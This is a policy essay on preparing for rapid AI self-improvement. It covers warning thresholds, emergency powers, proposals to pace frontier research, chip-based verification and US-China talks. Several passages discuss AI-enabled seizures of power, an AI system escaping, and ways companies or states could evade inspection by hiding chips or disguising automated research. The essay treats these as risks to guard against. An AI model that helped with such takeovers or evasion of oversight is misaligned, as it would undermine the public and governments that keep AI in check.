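| One day | The duty officer tells the named decision-maker and leaders of both parties in the legislature. The company saves its records, tightens access to the model and delays any new frontier training run. A second team of evaluators starts work. | The delay ends when the second team reports, normally by day 14 |
| One month | The decision-maker chooses between closer monitoring, a limit on computing power for automated research, and a pause. The legislature votes on any compulsory measure. | Officials lift every restriction within two days and publish the cause of the error |
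| One year | All emergency orders have expired. The legislature has either passed an ordinary law or decided against one, and an outside reviewer has published an account. | Officials correct the test or the threshold, and the evaluator keeps its access and funding |

The first step must be mild because many alarms will be false. Suppose a tripling happens in 5% of quarters, and evaluators report 90% of real triplings but also mistakenly report a tripling in 5% of the quarters without one. In 1,000 quarters, they would report 45 of the 50 real triplings and raise about 48 false alarms, so a single warning would have only about a 50% chance of being right.

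If the second team has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, a tripling that both teams report is about 94% likely to be real. It would be less certain if both teams relied on the same flawed data from the company, so the second team should collect its own. If the second team finds no tripling, there is still about a 9% chance that the first was right. Lifting the restrictions would then be reasonable, but the evaluators should repeat their measurement sooner than usual.

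A 14-day delay is acceptable whether or not AI progress has sped up. The company loses two weeks if the pace hasn't changed. If the pace has tripled, it loses what used to be six weeks of progress, but in that case the purpose of the delay is to gain time. The companies could promise this step in advance, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both voluntarily stopped work for about that long. In the United States, a promise would be more dependable than an emergency order, at least until Congress passes a law.

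The date for the main decision depends on how fast the danger grows. On Chan and colleagues' central figures, the pace would go from three times to ten times its starting level in a little over four months. A decision on day 30 would leave about three months to carry it out. A decision that had to wait for a new law might come too late, so the government needs to draft the order, and if possible secure the legal power to issue it, before the first call.

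If the second team is late, the delay should continue for one more fixed period, perhaps another 14 days. Otherwise, a company could end the delay by withholding data. The extension should be limited so that officials cannot keep a company idle indefinitely without evidence.

The warning also has to stay confidential for a short time. News of it would move the share price of a listed company such as Anthropic, and officials or evaluators could profit by trading before the public knew. The plan should bar everyone who knows from trading. It should also set a date, such as day 30, for telling the public, because secrecy after that would mainly protect the decision-maker from questions.

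A false alarm will embarrass the evaluator and annoy the company. If the evaluator loses access as a result, the next evaluator will wait for more certainty before raising an alarm. Reviewers should therefore judge the evaluator on whether they followed the agreed method, not on whether the alarm was correct.

### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

Governments often keep emergency powers longer than the public expected. A US national emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran began in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. Congress voted in 2019 to end an emergency Trump had declared over the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. It ended two years later, just after a new law made versions of some of its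 powers permanent.

AI would make this problem worse, because the government could gain a powerful tool as well as a legal power. Chan and colleagues warn that once AI runs key functions of the state, someone could seize power with help from fewer people. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) explains that a leader who attempts a coup needs subordinates to obey, and some may refuse. AI systems trained to follow one person's orders would remove that obstacle.

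However, weak government powers carry a similar danger. Forethought also considers the possibility that a company, or a few of its staff, could use advanced AI to overthrow a government. The obvious defence is close government oversight, up to nationalising the company. A safeguard against one kind of takeover can therefore make the other easier. This is a strong reason to separate the power to stop AI research from the power to use its results. For example, an official who can order a pause should not also gain control of the paused model.

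Time limits are the simplest protection, and legislatures can enforce them quickly if the law is clear. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the National Assembly voted within three hours to lift it, even though soldiers had entered the building. The American check is much weaker because Congress usually needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to end an emergency that the president wants to keep.

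The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter version in 2004. The legislature would have to renew emergency powers every two months, with majorities that rise to 60%, then 70%, then 80%. A government could keep the powers only while most of its opponents agreed they were needed. For AI, the drawback is that just over a fifth of legislators could eventually end a restriction that was still preventing a disaster. A government could reduce that risk by letting the power to stop research expire quickly and putting the less dangerous measures, such as protecting models from theft and reporting the pace of progress, into ordinary law.

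Forethought proposes that opposition parties and allied countries be able to audit the AI systems a government uses, and that they acquire the technical skill to do so. It also recommends setting up controls that prevent a small group from retraining those systems, and deciding in advance what an AI system should do when a president and a court give it conflicting orders. Chan and colleagues propose publishing key information about government AI systems and giving citizens and civil society timely access to AI that helps them detect and contest abuses. These measures would take much longer to set up than an emergency would allow, and nobody has tested them on an uncooperative government.

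Emergency plans need a separate rule against favouritism. An order that names one company may be fair if only that company's research has tripled in speed, but it could also be a political punishment. A law can help distinguish the two by setting the threshold for such orders before any company crosses it and applying it to every developer above a certain size. The company could then ask a court to check, within days, whether its own figures meet the threshold and whether a rival's do too. Judges would need to see the confidential evidence and have technical advisers who work for neither side.

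Some proposals would give the largest decisions to a broader group. Forethought describes a constitutional convention of 1,000 people from around the world, which would decide how to go through an intelligence explosion and what to do afterwards. Its first round might last a year. If AI were progressing at triple speed, that year would bring at least three years' worth of normal progress, so the convention would be useful only if governments could slow the research down first.

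## Keeping the option to slow down

Governments already have crude ways to slow AI down, such as closing data centres or delaying the release of a model. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But a company that can't release a model can still use it for research. Pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow without stopping progress, would require better tools. Governments would need to set a limit, measure whether companies keep to it, and check that foreign competitors do the same.

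Building these tools is a separate decision from using them, so people who disagree about when to slow down could still agree to build them. In his newsletter *Import AI 468*, Clark compares AI development to a car with an accelerator but no brake and few instruments.

### What the option is worth

Like the vaccine options described earlier, the ability to slow AI research lets a government make a small commitment now and wait for more information before making a larger one. This ability is valuable only if useful evidence arrives before the decision and the government can still act on it.

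Suppose slowing down would prevent 60 points of harm in a future with an intelligence explosion, but would waste 30 points of benefits in a future without one. The tools cost 2 points. One government decides now that it will slow AI research as soon as the tools are ready. Another builds the tools but uses them only if a warning sign appears, which happens in 80% of futures with an explosion and 10% of those without. Because the second government starts later, slowing down prevents only 50 points of harm. If p is the probability of an explosion, the average gains compared with doing nothing are:

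- Commit to slowing: 60p − 30(1 − p) − 2 = 90p − 32
- Build the option: 0.8 × 50p − 0.1 × 30(1 − p) − 2 = 43p − 5

| Probability of an explosion | Gain from committing | Gain from the option |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −27.5 | −2.9 |
| 15% | −18.5 | 1.5 |
| 30% | −5.0 | 7.9 |
| 55% | 17.5 | 18.7 |

An official who puts the probability of rapid AI self-improvement at 15% and one who puts it at 55% would disagree about committing to a slowdown, but both would gain from building the option to slow down. With these invented numbers, building the option is worthwhile only above a probability of about 12%, so an official who puts it at 5% would lose by doing so.

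Critics of keeping an option to slow down worry that governments will use it simply because they have it. If officials slowed research in 40% of the futures without an explosion instead of 10%, the option would be worth having only if the probability of an explosion were above about 27%. The rules for using the option therefore affect its value as much as its price does.

The option to slow down also loses its value if the tools for it are ready too late. On Chan and colleagues' central figures, if a government waited for full automation before starting a two-year programme to build the tools, it would get them months after the pace of progress had risen tenfold.

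### The employees' letter and Amodei's speed limit

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports 1,224 signatures, and the total later passed 1,300. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

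They turned to the government because no company thought it could slow down alone without falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. The letter did not specify what a limit would apply to, who would set it, or what evidence would justify using it.

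In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further and called for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous ones, but that researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

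He proposed three steps, which could overlap:

- Companies give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that outsiders can verify any promise to slow down.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This needs government support, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

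Even the first step is incomplete. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlined a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its elements: risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period lasts 14 days, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed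 limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei may lengthen it.

A waiting period limits how many times a year a company can use its latest model to help build the next. Suppose each new model takes 30 days to build and is 30% better than the one before. With a 14-day wait after each model, the company can build about eight a year, for an eightfold improvement. A 90-day wait reduces that to three models and a 2.2-fold improvement.

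In practice, the company would keep working with its older models during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller. It could also update a model a little every day and claim it never had a new one. A law would have to define a new model by its measured abilities, or limit the total improvement a company could use in its research within a given period.

### Moving resources instead of stopping

The Institute for Progress's pacing plan leaves more room for rapid progress. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes first identifying the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power away from that research. Some of these resources would go to serving customers and developing new applications,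 and the rest to making models safer or society more resilient.

Suppose a company uses 40% of its computing power for risky automated research and crosses a threshold. It might cut that share to 20% and shift 15% of its computing power to customers and 5% to safety. If research speed were proportional to computing power, the risky work would go half as fast, while the public got more use out of existing models. The company would keep earning money from all its machines, so it would have less reason to resist than if it had to switch them off.

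This approach could appeal to people who expect no intelligence explosion, because they would think companies will never reach the thresholds. Fist and colleagues argue that such a conditional rule lets people with different forecasts compromise. They also expect that progress under their design could be much faster than it is today. They want to prevent sudden jumps in ability, like the one in hacking that came with Anthropic's Mythos model, from happening every day.

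Several difficult questions remain open, including which research to limit and how much influence the government should have over where the resources go. Moving computing power from research to serving customers also slows research less than it seems to. Extra revenue from customers can pay for more chips, and more efficient methods for serving them also reduce the cost of running AI systems that do research. A government would have to track the absolute amount of computing power going to risky research as well as its share. If the company in the example doubled its stock of chips, 20% of the new total would equal the original 40%.

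### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, from July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. The group wrote it as a story that runs to 2040, but presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, the American government makes good choices while other governments pursue their own interests, sometimes by trying to cheat.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains how the agreement would work. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing chips, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other country could inspect. Once each country could see what the other was doing, they would agree on a pace for AI research. China might accept because it shares some of the same fears and is behind, so a deal that kept the two countries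 level would improve its position.

Plan A also treats going too slowly as dangerous, since arms control agreements often collapse. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years before the US left. Better chips and algorithms would also let people train dangerous systems with ever less equipment, until inspectors could no longer find every site that mattered. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the two countries to achieve their aims within a decade or two.

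The group's estimate of how many chips China could hide is central to the plan. The group thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. A training run that would take three months on all the chips would take almost 17 years on 1.5% of them.

But better algorithms would shorten that time. Chan and colleagues report that training efficiency has recently doubled about every 4.5 months. At that rate, six doublings would take a little over two years and would let the hidden chips do almost as much as the full stock could at the start. The decade-long estimate is plausible only if algorithms improve much more slowly under the agreement, or if a secret project with few chips for experiments can't keep up that rate. The two countries would have to guard new algorithms as carefully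 as chips, since a leak could cut years off the time available.

### A short pause agreed in advance

A pause could also be brief and automatic. In one version, the United States would promise now to stop frontier AI development for a month once AI reaches a threshold. A panel of experts would decide when that had happened, using technical tests, investment figures and economic data. During the pause, delegates would draft treaties on the issues that rapid progress would raise, including limits on AI, new weapons and the rights of AI systems that might be conscious. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

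By then, political leaders would know much more than they do now and could use better AI systems to help them think. A fixed moment would also give them a reason to act even if progress was speeding up gradually. A country with a lead of more than a month could stop without losing first place.

A month is very little time to write a treaty, so diplomats would need drafts in advance. The panel could also declare too early that the threshold had been reached, which would waste the pause and make a second one harder to obtain. If progress had already accelerated tenfold, a month's pause would delay advances that used to take ten months, but a convention called then might be too late to control the acceleration. This is a reason to start the pause automatically, before the delegates arrive.

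### Checking that others have slowed down

Large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to track than ideas or code. Only a few companies design these chips, and only a few factories make them. Inspectors could count each factory's output and trace every chip to a licensed buyer. They could also find large data centres from sales records and electricity use.

Smaller stocks of AI chips are harder to find. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Such a wide range makes it doubtful that anyone knows where 98.5% of the chips are. Smuggling would be harder if both governments searched for missing chips, but either government might hide some of its own.

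Software can help locate a chip by measuring how quickly the chip responds to a signal. Since nothing travels faster than light, a response within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,500 kilometres away. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has developed optional location software for its customers. But this method works only while the chip is connected and its owner hasn't tampered with it.

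Inspectors who know where the chips are also need a way to check how they are being used. For a training run, the operator could save regular snapshots of the model and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, which would commit the operator to the contents without revealing them. Inspectors could later choose stretches of training at random, repeat them on a trusted machine inside the data centre, and compare the results with the snapshots. If 1% of the stretches were misreported, checking 300 of them would give a 95% chance of catching at least one.

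Automated research is harder to recognise than training because an AI agent designing an experiment can use chips in much the same way as one writing software for a customer. A trusted program inside the data centre might sort the work by purpose and report only the totals, but it would have to work even if a company disguised its research as ordinary business.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They think states could eventually verify compliance this way, because anyone cheating would have to defeat several methods at once. However, engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of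 the technology. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues study agreements between states that don't trust one another and also find that more research is needed.

| Part of verification | What exists | What is still research or negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Counting new chips | A few known factories and export licences | Joint inspections at the factories |
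| Locating existing chips | Sales records, satellite images and optional location software | Finding small or deliberately hidden stocks |
| Checking training runs | Methods for repeating samples | Secure equipment that rival states would both trust |
| Checking automated research | Companies' own logs | Proving what AI agents are working on without exposing secrets |
| Inspection | Decades of practice with nuclear and chemical weapons | Any agreement to inspect AI data centres |

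Alexander expects that preparing the technology for inspecting data centres will take one to two years. Fist and colleagues recommend building a fully verifiable data centre, offering prizes for better methods, and developing ways for American intelligence agencies to monitor foreign computing power without anyone's cooperation. Such monitoring would be useful even if no agreement followed.

Partial verification could make cooperation worse. Clark summarises *Racing to Ruin*, a game theory paper from researchers at MIT and Columbia that models two companies whose research might cause a disaster that ends all profits for both. Each would like to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped. If trust is low, both race until the disaster happens. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first discourage a company from stopping, because it loses less by waiting for its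 rival to stop. Stopping becomes stable only when detection is fast enough. The model is simplified and has only two companies, but it suggests that governments should schedule everyone's slowdown for the same day instead of hoping that one company will go first.

### Talks between the United States and China

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. The governments' statements, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), differ mainly in wording, with the White House calling the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing calling them an AI dialogue. Both mention exchanging views on risks and benefits and a direct channel for reporting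 incidents, but neither quoted passage mentions a limit on the pace of AI research.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more details. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement "firmly in command". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned against illusions about how far they agree.

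Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. The agreement Bessent described is broader than the one between Xi and President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the White House included the 2024 agreement in its published account.

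An incident channel would help if an AI system escaped or attacked another country's networks, but it would not show whether either country had sped up its research. Fist and colleagues want American officials to use the dialogue to develop joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. By early December, the two governments did not appear to have announced either.

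### Arguments against slowing down

#### Lost benefits

Slower progress could delay medical cures and economic growth. Amodei's father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if a one-year slowdown delayed a cure for all cancers by a year, about that many more people would die. The slowdown would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 800. Anyone who thinks the danger is smaller than that, or that an extra year would not reduce it, has good reason to object to slowing down.

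Supporters of pacing reply that much of AI's benefit comes from using it, and that moving computing power from research to applications could deliver some cures sooner. This argument is more convincing for cures that existing models can help develop than for those that need a much better model. Building the tools for a slowdown doesn't delay treatments, though using them could.

#### Advantage to rivals

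A country or company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. The Institute for Progress estimates that America leads China by about eight months. If American companies halved their pace for a year while Chinese companies advanced at the old American pace, the lead would shrink to about two months. Amodei shares this concern and wants any slowdown to come with tighter controls on chips and stronger protection against model theft, so that China can't overtake America, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

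Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, so he considers the objection weaker. China might also slow down automatically if its companies depend on copying American advances. But chip controls make it harder to persuade Beijing to accept a joint agreement. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. A treaty like Plan A addresses that complaint better than Amodei's steps because it would bind both countries, but it would also require the US to give up some of its advantage.

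A law can bind every developer in a country. Without such a law, some developers hold back while others don't. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. Anthropic was postponing the training of its next model at the time.

#### Favouritism

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that the regulator was the weak point of the plan in Amodei's second essay. Le Pogam argued that Amodei wrote at length about making AI trustworthy, but not about the officials who could switch it off. Large companies with many lawyers could also shape the rules to keep smaller competitors out.

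The safeguards against favouritism in emergency orders, such as thresholds set in advance and a quick appeal to a court, would also help here. They don't remove the danger, because a government willing to ignore the courts could still misuse the tools, but such a government could also close a data centre by force without any pacing system.

#### Secret research

A limit might lead companies to continue research in secret. Elon Musk has said that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would widen the gap between what companies have and what outsiders know, so a pacing rule has to cover internal use from the start.

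Hidden projects would still have fewer chips, fewer staff and no customers to pay for the work, and any employee could expose them. Whether these disadvantages leave enough time depends on how quickly algorithms improve, as with the hidden chips in Plan A.

#### No need for a brake

VOA reports that Trump has promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" AI and considers it "almost completely good". Romero quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, argued in 2025 that AI is safer when developers work in the open than when a few companies build it in private. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, but openness helps outsiders find faults.

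People who hold these views could still support part of the option. Trump also said that "we have to watch it", and his administration set up the dialogue and incident channel. Measuring automated research would show whether the optimists are right. Their case against building the means to enforce a limit is stronger, since officials might use them after a false alarm. The invented example supports not building them for someone who puts the chance of an explosion below about 12%.

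### Arguments for stopping now

Others think an option to slow down is far too little. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, over 50,000 people had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

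Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz points out that these are different objections. If the problem is that China would continue, Amodei could support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would oppose even that pause because AI's benefits are too great, he should defend his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no such defence in the essay.

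A lasting ban would need much of the same machinery as pacing, including chip counts and inspectors, so supporters of the option can argue that their programme is also the first step towards a ban. But a temporary pause in one country would need much less, because the government would deal with a handful of known companies. The US could use some of its lead to pause first and negotiate afterwards, at the risk of losing that time if China refused.

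Whether to build the option to slow down later or pause immediately depends heavily on when the tools would be ready. Suppose a crude pause today would prevent the same 60 points of harm as in the earlier example, but waste 40 points of benefits if no explosion was coming. The pause would then be better than building the option only if the probability of an explosion was above about 61%. If the tools would arrive too late in half of the futures with an explosion, that threshold falls to about 45%. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and verification equipment may take until 2028, so there is a serious chance that the tools will arrive too late. A government that chooses the option needs to set a date by which the tools must work, and to reconsider a pause if they don't work by then.
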